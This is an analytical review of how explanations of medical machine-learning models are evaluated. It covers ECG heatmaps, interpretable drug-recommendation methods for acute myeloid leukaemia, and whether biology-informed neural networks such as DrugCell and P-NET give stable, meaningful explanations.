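Three heartbeats with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 would receive weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer then multiplies the network's internal description of each beat by its weight and adds the results. The first beat has a large share in this sum, but later layers may discard most of what it contributed. Because the weights are part of the model's own calculation, they seem more useful for explaining the model's output than for testing whether an explanation is correct.

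The reviewers use *performance decrease* to mean a perturbation test, in which researchers replace the highlighted parts of the ECG with zeros, random values or swapped data. Ayano and colleagues are sceptical of this test because it needs no ground truth, or record of the correct explanation. That seems a poor reason to discount it, since the test is meant to measure faithfulness and a cardiologist's marks would only help to measure plausibility. A better objection is that the altered recordings are unlike those the model was trained on.

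### The Jaccard index

The fifth evaluation uses the *Jaccard index*, another name for intersection over union, the measure that Jin and colleagues avoided. For two marked regions $A$ and $B$ it is:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a heatmap marks 120 ms of a heartbeat and a cardiologist marks 100 ms of the same beat as abnormal. The two regions share 80 ms. Together they cover 120 + 100 − 80 = 140 ms, so the index is 80/140 = 0.57. The index ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match.

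Very different heatmaps can get the same score. In each of these cases the cardiologist has marked the same 100 ms:

| Marked by the heatmap | Shared with the cardiologist | Abnormal part missed | Normal part marked | Jaccard index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 ms | 80 ms | 20 ms | 40 ms | 0.57 |
| 57 ms | 57 ms | 43 ms | 0 ms | 0.57 |
| 175 ms | 100 ms | 0 ms | 75 ms | 0.57 |

A cardiologist might accept the third heatmap, which covers the whole abnormality, and reject the second for missing almost half of it. The score also depends on a cut-off unrelated to the model. Heatmaps vary in brightness, so someone has to decide how bright a point must be to count as marked. With a stricter cut-off, the first heatmap might mark only 60 ms, all of it inside the cardiologist's region, and its score would rise to 0.60.

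The index cannot show that a heatmap is faithful to the model. The misleading P-wave heatmap from the earlier example could score 1 if the cardiologist had marked the same P wave, even though the model was using the electrical hum in another lead.

Ayano and colleagues describe a study in which Neves and colleagues compared their explanations with the output of a shapelet classifier, a second algorithm that looks for short stretches of signal typical of each class. No cardiologist was involved in the comparison. Ayano and colleagues point out that the shapelet classifier also makes errors, so the score may not reflect how good the explanations are. A high score means that the two algorithms picked out similar parts of the ECG, and both could have picked the same artefact.

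### Why there was nothing to compare the explanations with

Neves and colleagues may have used an algorithm as their reference because they had nothing better. Ayano and colleagues knew of no public ECG dataset that records the clinical reasons for each diagnosis. They name this and the lack of agreed measures as main causes of the weak evaluations. PTB-XL, one of the main public datasets, has 21,837 recordings and 71 classes, and the CODE dataset has more than 2.3 million recordings and 7 classes. In both, the labels give the diagnosis but not the location or shape of the abnormality.

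A dataset that lists only "left bundle branch block", a fault in electrical conduction to the left ventricle, leaves out the signs of the condition. According to the review, these include a QRS complex longer than 120 ms, broad R waves in leads I, V5 and V6, and no Q waves in V5 and V6. (The Q and R waves are parts of the QRS complex.) If a heatmap highlights lead V1, a researcher can't tell from the dataset whether a cardiologist would have looked there. To make a proper reference, someone would have to mark the relevant leads and waves in thousands of recordings and decide how to mark the absence of a Q wave.

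Some older datasets contain a rough reference for checking heatmaps. The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which has 48 half-hour recordings from two leads, labels individual abnormal beats. A researcher could use these labels to check whether a heatmap highlights a premature beat or the normal beats around it, but not whether it highlights the right part of the beat. Ayano and colleagues mention the labels but still call the datasets unfit for developing and testing explanation methods. That judgment is fair for diagnoses that depend on the shape of one wave in particular leads, but slightly too strong for diagnoses that depend on single beats.

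Paying doctors to mark the recordings would be expensive, and they would make mistakes. The review cites a study of 195 physicians in which residents missed 13.4% of heart attacks and 64.6% of second-degree atrioventricular blocks, a fault in the signal between the heart's upper and lower chambers. Trustworthy reference marks would therefore need experienced readers, probably several for each recording.

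Asking cardiologists to mark the relevant part of the ECG tracing would not work for some models in the review, such as those that predict cardiac arrest or pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the blood vessels of the lungs). A cardiologist may not know which part to mark for either condition.

### How well the evidence supports the verdict

Ayano and colleagues conclude that the explanations are "not easily understandable" and that researchers have not evaluated them rigorously. Their tables support the second claim well. Experts checked almost none of the visual explanations, the one Jaccard comparison used a doubtful reference, and almost half of the articles dealt with only two conditions. An explanation that looks sensible when a model separates atrial fibrillation from everything else may not look sensible when a model distinguishes dozens of diagnoses.

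The claim about understanding has much less support. The reviewers argue that a heatmap shows which regions matter but not why, and that a physician unfamiliar with machine learning may not know how to interpret it. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment in which physicians tried to use the heatmaps. Elsewhere they contradict this claim by calling visual observation a possible gold standard, on the grounds that physicians find visual explanations easy to understand. They propose involving physicians while a method is still being developed, which would at least produce evidence on the question.

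### What later reviewers changed

Reviews of ECG classification have changed their verdict little since 2022, but they now use broader criteria. In *ECG-based data-driven solutions for diagnosis and prognosis of cardiovascular diseases*, Moreno-Sánchez, García-Isla and colleagues (2024) analysed 101 papers from an initial 637 references published between 2007 and February 2023. One of their six research questions was about explainability. They grouped it with bias and with ethical, legal and social issues as part of trustworthiness, and concluded that many ECG models fall short on all of these.

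Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues did not require a study to explain its model, so their sample gives a broader view of ECG research than Ayano's. But their data extraction plan had an item for which explanation techniques each study used, and no separate item for whether anyone had tested them. Their main measures of a model's quality were accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it. A study could therefore satisfy both items with good accuracy and a SHAP plot that nobody had checked.

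They also point out that most papers on "prognostic" models don't report how long before the illness the ECG was recorded, so the disease may already have been present. A heatmap from one of these models might highlight a sign of existing disease, which a doctor could mistake for an early warning.

Nguifo, Zago and colleagues, in *Addressing Explainability, Transparency and Interpretability Requirements of AI Models for ECG Analysis*, reviewed 60 studies for the 2025 Computing in Cardiology conference. They went further than Ayano's group in asking about the model's place in a clinic:

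| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 60 studies |
| --- | --- |
| Used post-hoc explanations | 80% |
| Reported metrics such as AUC | About 65% |
| Addressed human oversight | 42% |
| Discussed effects on the efficiency of healthcare | 28% |
| Compared the model with a non-explainable one | Under 25% |
| Adjusted the model's outputs after feedback from experts | 18% |
| Tested fairness across ethnic groups | 12% |
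| Included measures to protect privacy | Under 10% |

Researchers can address human oversight simply by discussing it, so the share who changed something after hearing from experts (18%, or about 11 studies) is more informative. Only about seven studies tested fairness across ethnic groups, although Ayano and colleagues had noted that the same disease can look different on an ECG depending on a patient's age and race. Expert feedback and fairness tests are useful, but they don't test a model's explanations. A model could be equally accurate for every ethnic group and still have heatmaps that misrepresent how it reaches its predictions. Few studies compared explainable models with non-explainable ones, so it is also hard to tell whether explainability reduced accuracy.

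Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, in their July 2026 overview of AI and the ECG, cite a systematic review of 45 studies, probably the one that Manimaran and colleagues published in 2025. They report its conclusion that explainable AI for ECGs is still "fragmented and insufficiently validated for deployment", with unresolved concerns about stability, computing time and readiness for regulators. They don't give the counts behind this conclusion, so it is weaker evidence than the tables in Ayano's review. The reviews cover overlapping years and probably many of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent reviews would be. Two other findings support the conclusion more directly. Salih and colleagues found that 43% of heart studies did not assess their explanations at all, and Arends and colleagues found in tests that attribution methods for ECG models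 had limited reliability.

Not every recent reviewer looks at explanations. The stated aims of *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*, a systematic review of evidence up to May 2026, are to assess performance, methods and risk of bias.

Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz also use a criterion that conflicts with that of Ayano and colleagues, who want explanations to match how physicians reason about an ECG. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz complain that explanations often highlight features doctors already recognise, which reassures doctors but rarely changes what they do. A heatmap that highlights a raised ST segment in an obvious heart attack would satisfy Ayano and colleagues but not Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz.

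## How did a precision oncology review rank six models?

Reviewers of ECG models mostly judged explanations that other researchers had published. Gimeno and colleagues trained the six drug-recommendation methods themselves, so they could test them directly. They concluded that MOM and ODT, the two methods that produce decision trees, were the most interpretable. That conclusion looks right for the question they asked, but their scoring has serious faults.

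The review gives practical reasons for wanting readable models. It says that following a treatment guideline without knowing the reasons for it is "difficult, if not reckless" for a physician. Patients have to consent to treatment, which is easier if someone can explain how the method chose the drug. Physicians who understand a method can also help to correct it.

### From 24 methods to six

The review found 24 machine learning methods and judged 10 of them explainable. Five of the 10 did not solve the problem of choosing a drug for a given patient. That should leave five, but the review names only four: MOM, BOSO, KRL and LOBICO. It then dropped LOBICO, which predicts a category for each drug instead of a number, so it can't rank them. The review added Lasso, a standard kind of regression, as a control and introduced two models of its own, ODT and Multinomial Lasso.

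The main text names no databases or search terms, so a reader could not repeat the search from it. It gives general reasons for excluding methods. The authors consider neural networks and ensembles (models that combine many smaller ones) difficult to understand, and they prefer methods that use few variables. Only decision trees and regressions met both requirements. The standard versions did not fit the drug-assignment problem, so the authors adapted them.

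Azuaje (2019), in *Artificial intelligence for precision oncology*, shares this view of ensembles and counts random forests as black boxes. Because of the early exclusion, the ranking compares only models that were already considered readable. It doesn't show how a neural network would have scored, including networks such as DrugCell whose layout copies known biology.

### The patients and the drug score

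All six methods were trained on BeatAML2, a collection of data on acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer that starts in the bone marrow. Laboratories had tested many drugs on each patient's cells outside the body. The methods were trained on data from 247 patients and tested on data from 142 who joined the project later. In *Optimal Decision Trees Algorithm*, the manual for the ODT software, Eceiza, Ruiz and colleagues describe a version of the data that covers 70 mutations and 119 drugs. A further test used 23 leukaemia cell lines (cancer cells that laboratories keep growing indefinitely) from a separate project called GDSC.

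The usual measure of a drug's strength is its IC50, the concentration that kills half the cells. A low IC50 indicates a strong drug, but it can also simply mean that the drug is poisonous. Always picking the drug with the lowest IC50 would often have meant recommending elesclomol, which the paper describes as extremely toxic.

They used a corrected score called IC50*, which Gimeno, San José-Enériz and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Explainable artificial intelligence for precision medicine in acute myeloid leukemia*. It is the logarithm of a drug's IC50 minus the drug's average log IC50 across all patients, and lower is better. Suppose drug X has a log IC50 of −2 in every patient, while drug Y averages 1 but drops to 0 in one patient. For that patient, X scores 0 and Y scores −1, so Y counts as the right drug, even though killing the same share of cells takes 100 times as high a concentration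 of Y as of X.

The authors argue that doctors can make up for this by adjusting the dose. The correction favours drugs that suit particular patients, which is the point of precision medicine, but a drug that worked very well in everybody would get no credit for it. They acknowledge that the score is not a full solution and that someone still has to consider toxicity and whether the drug reaches the tumour at a useful concentration.

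### How the methods choose a drug

**MOM** (multi-dimensional module optimization) produces a short list of yes-or-no questions, with a drug attached to each. It uses an optimisation technique that guarantees the best possible list for the training data, within limits set in advance. In their 2022 paper, Gimeno and colleagues applied it to 319 patients and got this result:

| Check in this order | Drug | Patients |
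| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutation in the FLT3 gene | Quizartinib | 103 |
| inv(16), a rearranged chromosome | Trametinib | 15 |
| Mutation in the NRAS gene | Selumetinib | 42 |
| None of these | Crizotinib | 159 |

**Lasso** predicts the response to each drug by adding up weights for the patient's mutations. During training, a penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which removes those mutations from the formula. **BOSO** is a related method that searches more directly for a small set of useful variables. In *BOSO*, Valcárcel, San José-Enériz and colleagues (2022) used both methods to predict the effect of the drug methotrexate on cancer cells. BOSO used about 10 genes on average, and Lasso used more than 56. Their accuracy was almost the same, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.62 between predicted and measured responses.

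Lasso and BOSO are "drug-centred", meaning they predict how well one drug will work. To choose a treatment, the review ran each model for every drug and took the best prediction. The other four methods recommend a drug directly.

**Multinomial Lasso** gives each patient one vote to share among the drugs. The share for drug $d$ is

$$z_d = \frac{e^{-K r_d}}{\sum_i e^{-K r_i}}$$

where $r_d$ is the patient's resistance to the drug divided by their resistance to the best drug, and $K$ controls how unequal the shares are. For three drugs with $r$ values of 1, 2 and 4, setting $K=1$ gives shares of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. With $K=5$ the best drug gets over 99%, and with $K=0$ each gets a third. The regression then learns to predict these shares, so a near miss costs it less than a bad choice.

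*Kernelized rank learning for personalized drug recommendation* (He, Folkman and Borgwardt, 2018) introduced **KRL** (Kernelized Rank Learning), which learns to rank drugs without predicting the exact response to each. KRL has no step that discards variables, so it uses all 70 mutations.

### How ODT builds its tree

An ordinary classification tree splits patients so that the members of each group mostly belong to the same class. ODT (Optimal Decision Trees) chooses a biomarker and two drugs at the same time, one drug for patients with the biomarker and one for patients without it. It looks for the combination that gives the highest total sensitivity:

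$$\max_{m,\,d_1,\,d_2}\;\; \sum_{p:\,x_{pm}=1} y_{p d_1} \;+ \sum_{p:\,x_{pm}=0} y_{p d_2}$$

Here $y_{pd}$ is the sensitivity of patient $p$ to drug $d$, and $x_{pm}$ is 1 if the patient has mutation $m$ and 0 otherwise. Gene expression is continuous, so ODT also searches for the best threshold.

Suppose four patients have these sensitivities, where higher is better:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 |
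| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Drug 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 8 |

Patients 1 and 2 have mutation A, and patients 1 and 3 have mutation B. ODT tries both:

| Split on | Best drug with the mutation | Best drug without it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutation A | Drug 1: 9 + 8 = 17 | Drug 2: 7 + 8 = 15 | **32** |
| Mutation B | Drug 1: 9 + 2 = 11 | Drug 2: 2 + 8 = 10 | **21** |

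Giving everyone the same drug would score 20, so mutation B is almost useless for choosing a treatment. Splitting patients by mutation A gives each of them their best drug, so ODT would select it. The real software uses resistance scores such as IC50*, where, unlike in this example, lower is better.

ODT then repeats the search inside each group. It stops when a group has too few patients or when both halves would get the same drug. Because ODT optimizes each split separately, the whole tree may not be optimal, despite the method's name. If two mutations affect the choice of drug only in combination, splitting on either one alone may not improve the total, and ODT could miss both.

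A few extreme responses can also dominate a sum. If three patients have sensitivities of 25, 1 and 1 to one drug and 8, 8 and 8 to another, the first drug ranks higher, with a total of 27 against 24, even though it helps only one of them. The researchers therefore tested a version called ODT Sqrt, which adds up the square roots of the sensitivities. The totals become 7 and about 8.5, so the second drug ranks higher.

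### What the tests found

The authors tested or graded each of the four parts of their definition of interpretability:

- *Accuracy* is how close the recommended drug's IC50* is to that of the best drug for the patient.
- *Multi-omics capacity* is whether the method can use gene expression as well as mutations.
- *Explainability* covers whether the method ranks its variables by importance, gives decision criteria that are easy to apply, and works in an understandable way.
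- *Implementability* is how easily a laboratory or clinic could use the method, including how long it takes to train.

They found no significant difference in accuracy between the methods. The ranking also changed from test to test. Multinomial Lasso did worst in cross-validation, where they repeatedly held back a fifth of the training patients, but it did best on the 142 later patients. ODT did best in cross-validation and worst on the cell lines. Tests this small could easily miss a real difference, especially the one on 23 cell lines.

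The review also tested whether each drug worked better in the patients a model recommended it for than in everyone else. For ODT, the difference was significant for two of eight drugs in the later patients and one of four in the cell lines. For ODT Sqrt, it was significant for three of seven and one of two. The review notes that small samples make significance hard to reach. Still, for most of the drugs, a doctor could follow the tree to a recommendation without good evidence that the branch picks out the right patients.

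Gene expression was more useful than mutations. In the later patients, all four methods trained on gene expression did significantly better with it than with mutations. MOM can't use gene expression, so one of the two methods the review calls most interpretable is limited to the less informative data.

The clearest differences were in size and speed:

| Method | Variables used | Training time, mutations | Training time, gene expression |
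| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ODT | Under 10 | 0.34 seconds | Under 5 seconds |
| MOM | Under 10 | Under 3 minutes | Cannot use it |
| Multinomial Lasso | 20 or fewer | About 12 seconds | About 12 seconds |
| Lasso | 20 or fewer | About 10 seconds | About 100 seconds |
| BOSO | 49 | 4 minutes | Over 1.5 hours |
| KRL | 70 | About 19 minutes | Not tested |

### The star table

The authors summarised their verdict in a table that gives each method between zero and three stars on nine points. They did not add up the stars, but the totals make the gap easy to see:

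| | ODT | MOM | Multinomial Lasso | Lasso | BOSO | KRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts gene expression | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accepts mutations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Small number of variables | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Understandable method | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives decision criteria | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy to validate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
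| Considers physician's experience | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Produces a clinical guideline | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low computational burden | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **19** | **17** | **6** | **6** | **4** | **3** |

The review calls accuracy strictly necessary but leaves it out of the table. It found no significant differences in accuracy, so including it would probably not have changed the ranking.

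Every method gets one star in the row for understandable methods, so the row can't be used to rank them. The equal scores also conflict with the article's text, where the authors call KRL the least explainable method and say it is much harder to tell which mutations matter in it.

The scoring for size is too coarse. Lasso gets no stars with 20 variables, and neither does KRL with 70. The review gives no cut-off and doesn't explain why a method with 20 variables gets no stars when one with nine would get full marks. The computing row is also hard to justify. MOM gets two stars, the same as Lasso, although it takes much longer to train and needs three software environments. In their 2022 paper, Gimeno and colleagues reported that MOM took 2.5 hours on a standard desktop computer.

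Several rows in the table reward the same property. A tree automatically gives decision criteria, and those criteria are a clinical guideline once written down. ODT earns four stars across these two rows, and Lasso earns none. The table has no row for ranking variables by importance, even though the review lists that as part of explainability. The regression methods would have done well on it, since they provide a weight for every biomarker they use.

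KRL also seems to have lost a star by mistake. Gimeno and colleagues say it accepts only yes-or-no data such as mutations, but He, Folkman and Borgwardt (2018) show results for KRL with gene expression and three other kinds of data on a conference poster about the method. With the extra star, KRL would tie with BOSO, still far behind the trees.

Most of the rows depend on the authors' judgement. They did not ask any clinicians to rate the methods or use them to choose a drug. They also don't explain how a tree takes a physician's experience into account, yet the row for this gives both trees three stars and the other methods none. The variable counts are what Doshi-Velez and Kim call functionally grounded evidence, and nobody had shown that these counts predict what a haematologist can understand.

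The order of the methods stays the same if only the most objective rows count (the two for types of data and those for the number of variables and computing). ODT then has eight stars, MOM six, the two Lasso methods four each, BOSO two and KRL one. But MOM's lead over Lasso shrinks from 11 stars to two, and it would shrink to one if Lasso got a single star for using 20 variables. Most of the gap in the full table therefore comes from judgements that nobody outside the team checked.

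### Who made the methods

Four of the six methods come from the review's own team: the two new ones, plus MOM, which Gimeno and Rubio helped to develop, and BOSO, which Rubio helped to develop. MOM and the six-way comparison both appear in *Interpretable precision medicine for acute myeloid leukemia* (Gimeno-Combarro, 2023), a doctoral thesis that Rubio co-supervised.

The group ranked its own BOSO second to last, so it didn't simply favour its own work. It also released its code, so others can check the measurements. A less obvious problem is that the group had already designed MOM to produce a short tree that looks like a treatment guideline, and then chose criteria that reward those features. A group that had spent years on regression might have rewarded a clear ranking of the variables instead.

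For comparison, *Machine Learning for Multi-Omics Characterization of Blood Cancers*, a systematic review, names decision trees and logistic regression as the most intrinsically explainable algorithms. On that view, ODT and the Lasso methods should be much closer together. The review also found that about half of the studies ranked variables by importance, which was the most common way to make models explainable.

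### Is the number of variables a good measure?

Gimeno and colleagues argue that treatment guidelines with few biomarkers are easier to understand. They acknowledge that a low count does not make a method understandable, so they added the other grades. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer.

However, the result depends on what the doctor wants to know. BOSO needs as few as five variables to predict the response to some drugs. A doctor who has one of those drugs in mind could find BOSO as easy to use as a tree. BOSO uses different variables for different drugs, so a doctor choosing among all the drugs needs all 49 variables.

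The number of variables can also understate how complicated a regression is. Lasso uses up to 20 mutations, but each has a separate weight for each of the 119 drugs, which makes up to 2,380 weights. For a patient with three of the mutations, a doctor would have to add up three weights for every drug and compare 119 totals. With ODT, the doctor would check a few mutations in order. This is a better argument for trees than the one in the star table. Counting weights could also change the order of the lower-ranked models. If BOSO used only five variables per drug, it would have 595 weights, far fewer than Lasso, despite using more variables overall.

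Researchers can also ask what kinds of explanation a model makes possible. *Trust me if you can*, a survey of models that predict drug sensitivity, distinguishes explanations based on important features, on similar patients, and on small changes that would alter the prediction. A tree makes it easy to find such changes. In MOM's tree, a patient who gets selumetinib because of an NRAS mutation would get crizotinib without the mutation. Finding the equivalent change for KRL would require running the software again.

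The count also ignores what the variables are. *ODT*, a software guide by Eceiza, Ruiz and colleagues (2024), shows a tree that uses the expression of only five genes. The first split depends on whether expression of the gene VCAN is above 6.53. A doctor can follow that rule easily, but the number has meaning only if the doctor's laboratory measures and processes gene expression in the same way as the laboratory that produced the original data. Gimeno and colleagues avoided comparing expression data from different technologies. A tree with seven mutations would be longer but probably easier to use in another hospital.

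### When two readable trees disagree

Eceiza and colleagues also print a tree that ODT learned from the mutations of the 247 training patients. It checks seven mutations and ends in eight different drugs. FLT3, the first gene in MOM's tree, does not appear in it at all. The two trees would treat some patients differently:

| The patient's only relevant alteration | MOM's tree | ODT's tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
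| FLT3 | Quizartinib | Quizartinib |
| NRAS | Selumetinib | Trametinib |
| inv(16) | Trametinib | JNJ-28312141 |
| TP53 | Crizotinib | XAV-939 |
| None | Crizotinib | Quizartinib |

Some disagreement is to be expected, because the researchers trained the trees on different releases of the data, with different patients and drugs. The NRAS row is also less worrying because selumetinib and trametinib act on the same signalling pathway. But a doctor who understood both trees perfectly would still not know which to follow.

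The missing FLT3 gene is more puzzling, because quizartinib is a drug that blocks FLT3. In ODT's tree, quizartinib is the treatment for patients with none of the seven mutations. FLT3 is probably missing because FLT3 and NRAS mutations rarely occur together, as Gimeno and colleagues found in their work on MOM. Many patients with FLT3 mutations would therefore reach the end of the tree and get quizartinib, along with patients who have no FLT3 mutation. The tree shows every step of the decision but omits the biological fact that would help a haematologist make sense of it.

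MOM's tree has a similar gap. It assigns crizotinib to half of the 319 patients because they lack three alterations. Crizotinib is approved for lung cancer, and nobody had tested it in a clinical trial for this leukaemia when the MOM paper came out. The tree shows which patients should get the drug but not why, because the reason is in the laboratory measurements and the optimisation.

The star table has no row for stability either. Gimeno and colleagues tested MOM's stability by training it on 10 different subsets of the patients. Groups defined by FLT3 and NRAS appeared every time, but the inv(16) group appeared only three times. A doctor reading the printed tree could not tell that one of its three questions was much less certain than the others. The review reports no such test for ODT.

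### Later use of ODT and the four criteria

Sada Del Real and Rubio, two of the review's three authors, used the same four criteria again in *Enhancing Tree-Based Machine Learning for Personalized Drug Assignment* (2025), which compared ODT with random forests and XGBoost, another method that combines many trees. The 2023 review had ruled out such ensembles as difficult to understand. The new article describes them as having "robustness, interpretability, and strong performance", although it later describes their decisions as less transparent than ODT's.

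With gene expression data, ODT had a mean IC50* of 1.87 in the later BeatAML2 patients, and the best random forests had 1.88. ODT used as few as five genes, while the ensembles typically used hundreds. But ODT chose the single best drug for only 10 patients, compared with 18 for one of the random forests. It made up some of the difference by choosing more drugs that ranked third, so which method looks better depends on whether a near-best drug is good enough.

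On the 23 GDSC cell lines, ODT now had the best mean score among methods trained on mutations, but in 2023 it had the worst median on cell lines from the same source. The two articles used different averages and compared ODT with different methods, and the settings may also have changed. Even so, the reversal suggests that these cell lines are a poor basis for ranking methods.

Sada Del Real and Rubio changed the explainability criterion slightly. They still counted variables, but they also considered whether someone could draw the model's logic or extract an importance score for each variable, which gives some credit to models that are not trees. They did not ask doctors to try the models. They say their claim of clinical feasibility rests "solely on computational performance and interpretability", and they leave formal validation by oncologists for future work.

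## Is a cancer model interpretable because it is built from known biology?

Gimeno and colleagues excluded neural networks because people find them too hard to follow. Other researchers try to make the networks readable by building them so that each hidden unit (one of the small calculations between input and output) stands for a named gene, pathway or process in the cell. A pathway is a set of molecules that interact to do a particular job, such as repairing DNA. Reviewers have often called these networks interpretable, but experiments suggest that the names are less informative than they look.

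### How DrugCell produces an explanation

DrugCell predicts how strongly a drug will affect a cancer cell. Kuenzi, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Drug Response and Synergy Using a Deep Learning Model*, trained it on 1,235 cell lines and 684 drugs. One branch of the network receives the drug's chemical structure and is an ordinary black box. The other receives a list of 3,008 genes, each marked as mutated or not. This second branch copies the structure of the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue that arranges biological processes in a hierarchy and lists the genes involved in each. It has units for 2,086 processes. Each gene feeds only into the units for processes it belongs to, and the units for narrow processes feed into those for the broader processes that contain them.

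Many similar networks are simpler and have a single layer of pathways. The unit for pathway $p$ typically has a value such as

$$h_p = \tanh\Big(\sum_g M_{gp}\,w_{gp}\,x_g\Big)$$

where $x_g$ is the measurement for gene $g$, and $M_{gp}$ is 1 if a database lists the gene in the pathway and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_{gp}$ is learned in training, and the tanh function squeezes the total to between −1 and 1. Researchers treat $h_p$ as the state of the pathway, so they may read a low value as a sign that the pathway is inactive.

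DrugCell's developers explain its predictions for a drug by ranking the processes with a score called RLIPP (relative local improvement in predictive power). The score compares how well a process's own units predict the response with how well its subprocesses' units predict it. A high score means that combining the subprocesses improved the network's prediction.

Samal, Loers and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and challenges in interpretable deep learning for drug sensitivity prediction*, point out a flaw in ranking biological processes by their percentage improvement over their subprocesses. If process X has a correlation of 0.60 with the drug response and its subprocesses have 0.55, X improves on them by 9%. If process Y has a correlation of 0.30 and its subprocesses have 0.10, Y improves on them by 200%. Y therefore ranks far higher, even though X's correlation with the response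 is twice as high.

### What reviewers accept as biological insight

Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (*A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer*, 2023) searched two databases for work from 2018 to early 2022 and selected 42 studies from 661 records. They found no formal definition of biological interpretability, so they proposed their own concept, "bio-centric interpretability". It covers how well a model's structure matches known biology, what researchers can learn by analysing its outputs, and whether the results are biologically plausible.

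According to the review, all the studies attributed their improved interpretability to biological knowledge. This can't mean all 42 studies, because the review also describes several models that used no biological knowledge. Its percentages are consistent with a total of 31 models that used it.

The reviewers agree with the studies that building more biological knowledge into a model makes the later analysis more interpretable. But they had no measure of interpretability that could have contradicted this conclusion. Their data extraction form recorded which explanation method each study used, but not whether anyone had tested the explanations.

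They do recognise that researchers often present agreement with known biology as proof that a model is plausible, and they warn that even untrained networks can produce explanations that look meaningful. In one of their examples, the developers of DeepMOCCA, a survival model, compared its top-ranked genes with a list of known cancer genes. The developers used genes on the list to interpret the ranking and treated high-ranking genes missing from the list as hypotheses for new research, so almost any result would have looked like a success.

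In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) counted how many of 25 models had undergone stricter tests. They found one model that its developers had trained repeatedly, and one whose explanations the developers had compared with those of networks trained on shuffled outcomes.

Samal and colleagues looked more closely at nine drug-sensitivity models, five of them with connections based on known biology. The evidence that developers offered for their explanations was mostly thin:

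| Model | Evidence offered | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DrugCell | A drug combination suggested by the model worked in the laboratory | Its pathways for another drug did not match gene expression data |
| HiDRA | Target genes of two drugs received more attention in one cell line | Nobody checked the pathways |
| PathDNN | A relevant cancer pathway often ranked highly in eight cell lines | Nobody knows how the drug works, and the other top pathways went undiscussed |
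| ParsVNN | Its genes overlapped with known cancer genes, and some of its processes were linked to survival | Neither shows how a drug works |
| SWnet | Selected genes were close to the drug's target in a protein network in two case studies | Most genes selected for other drugs were unrelated to the drug or its target |
| consDeepSignaling | None | No validation |

Samal and colleagues criticise developers for discussing the genes and pathways that agree with the literature and ignoring the rest. They also say there is no good ground truth for a drug's mechanism. They still describe DrugCell as a successful use of interpretable deep learning because of a laboratory result. DrugCell's developers treated cells from the lung cancer line A427 with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, a second compound that blocks the breakdown of sugar, or both. The combination was more effective than either alone.

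That is better evidence than a literature search, since the experiment could have failed. But two drugs often kill more cells together even if they act independently. If one leaves 60% of the cells alive and the other leaves 70%, the two together would leave 42% without any interaction. Even a real interaction would show only that the model had produced a useful idea, and it could do that even if its units didn't track the processes they are named after.

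### Does a unit track its pathway?

The argument for these networks is that each unit represents a real process, so the most important units show how a drug works or why a cancer spreads. For this to hold, the units must track the processes they are named after, and their ranking by importance must stay much the same when the network is retrained, since a mechanism in the cell doesn't depend on the random numbers used to start training. If the biology helps, a network with random connections should also perform worse.

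In the formula above, the database sets $M_{gp}$, which determines only which genes a unit can use. Training sets the weights to make predictions accurate, whether or not the unit resembles the pathway. A unit labelled "DNA repair" might be connected to 40 genes but give almost all its weight to one, which may also belong to a dozen other pathways. The sign of a tanh unit's output is also arbitrary. If every weight into and out of the unit changed sign, the network would make the same predictions, but a pathway that had looked active would look inactive.

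DrugCell's developers compared gene expression in the 25 cell lines most sensitive to the drug docetaxel with that in the 25 most resistant, and listed the pathways that differed. Samal and colleagues report that this list was distinct from the one DrugCell produced. The mismatch doesn't prove DrugCell wrong, because the model represents each cell line only by its mutations, and a pathway's activity can change without any mutation in its genes. For the same reason, a DrugCell unit can't reliably show how active a pathway is in a particular tumour.

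### Does the ranking survive retraining?

Fortelny had already met this problem while developing networks based on signalling proteins. *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (2020) reports that ordinary training gave accurate predictions, but the scores for individual units were poorly reproducible. Networks often contain several routes that carry the same information, and the random starting weights affect which one training strengthens.

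Esser-Skala and Fortelny later tested P-NET, a well-known network that predicts whether prostate cancer has spread. It has units for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways and uses data from 1,013 patients. They retrained it 50 times, changing only the starting weights. Accuracy and the importance of many units stayed about the same, but the importance of other units changed considerably. In each of the last two layers, the unit ranked first in the published network ranked second in the retrained ones. Importance scores were much less stable in DTox, another network of this kind. The correlation between the scores of two retrained versions ranged from −0.98 to 0.98, so some versions almost reversed the ranking of others.

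Averaging over many retrained networks helps with this but can't remove a bias they all share. To look for one, Esser-Skala and Fortelny shuffled the patients' outcomes so that P-NET had nothing real to learn. Its predictions fell to about the level of guessing, but some units still received high scores, and they were largely the same ones each time. These tended to be units that many others could reach through the network. A stable ranking can therefore result from how the database connects the units, without reflecting anything about the patients.

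The same bias affected comparisons between diseases. When the researchers trained P-NET on four types of cancer, the importance scores for different cancers had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83. After they subtracted the scores obtained with shuffled data, the correlations fell to between −0.02 and 0.47. This suggests much of the apparent similarity came from the network's structure.

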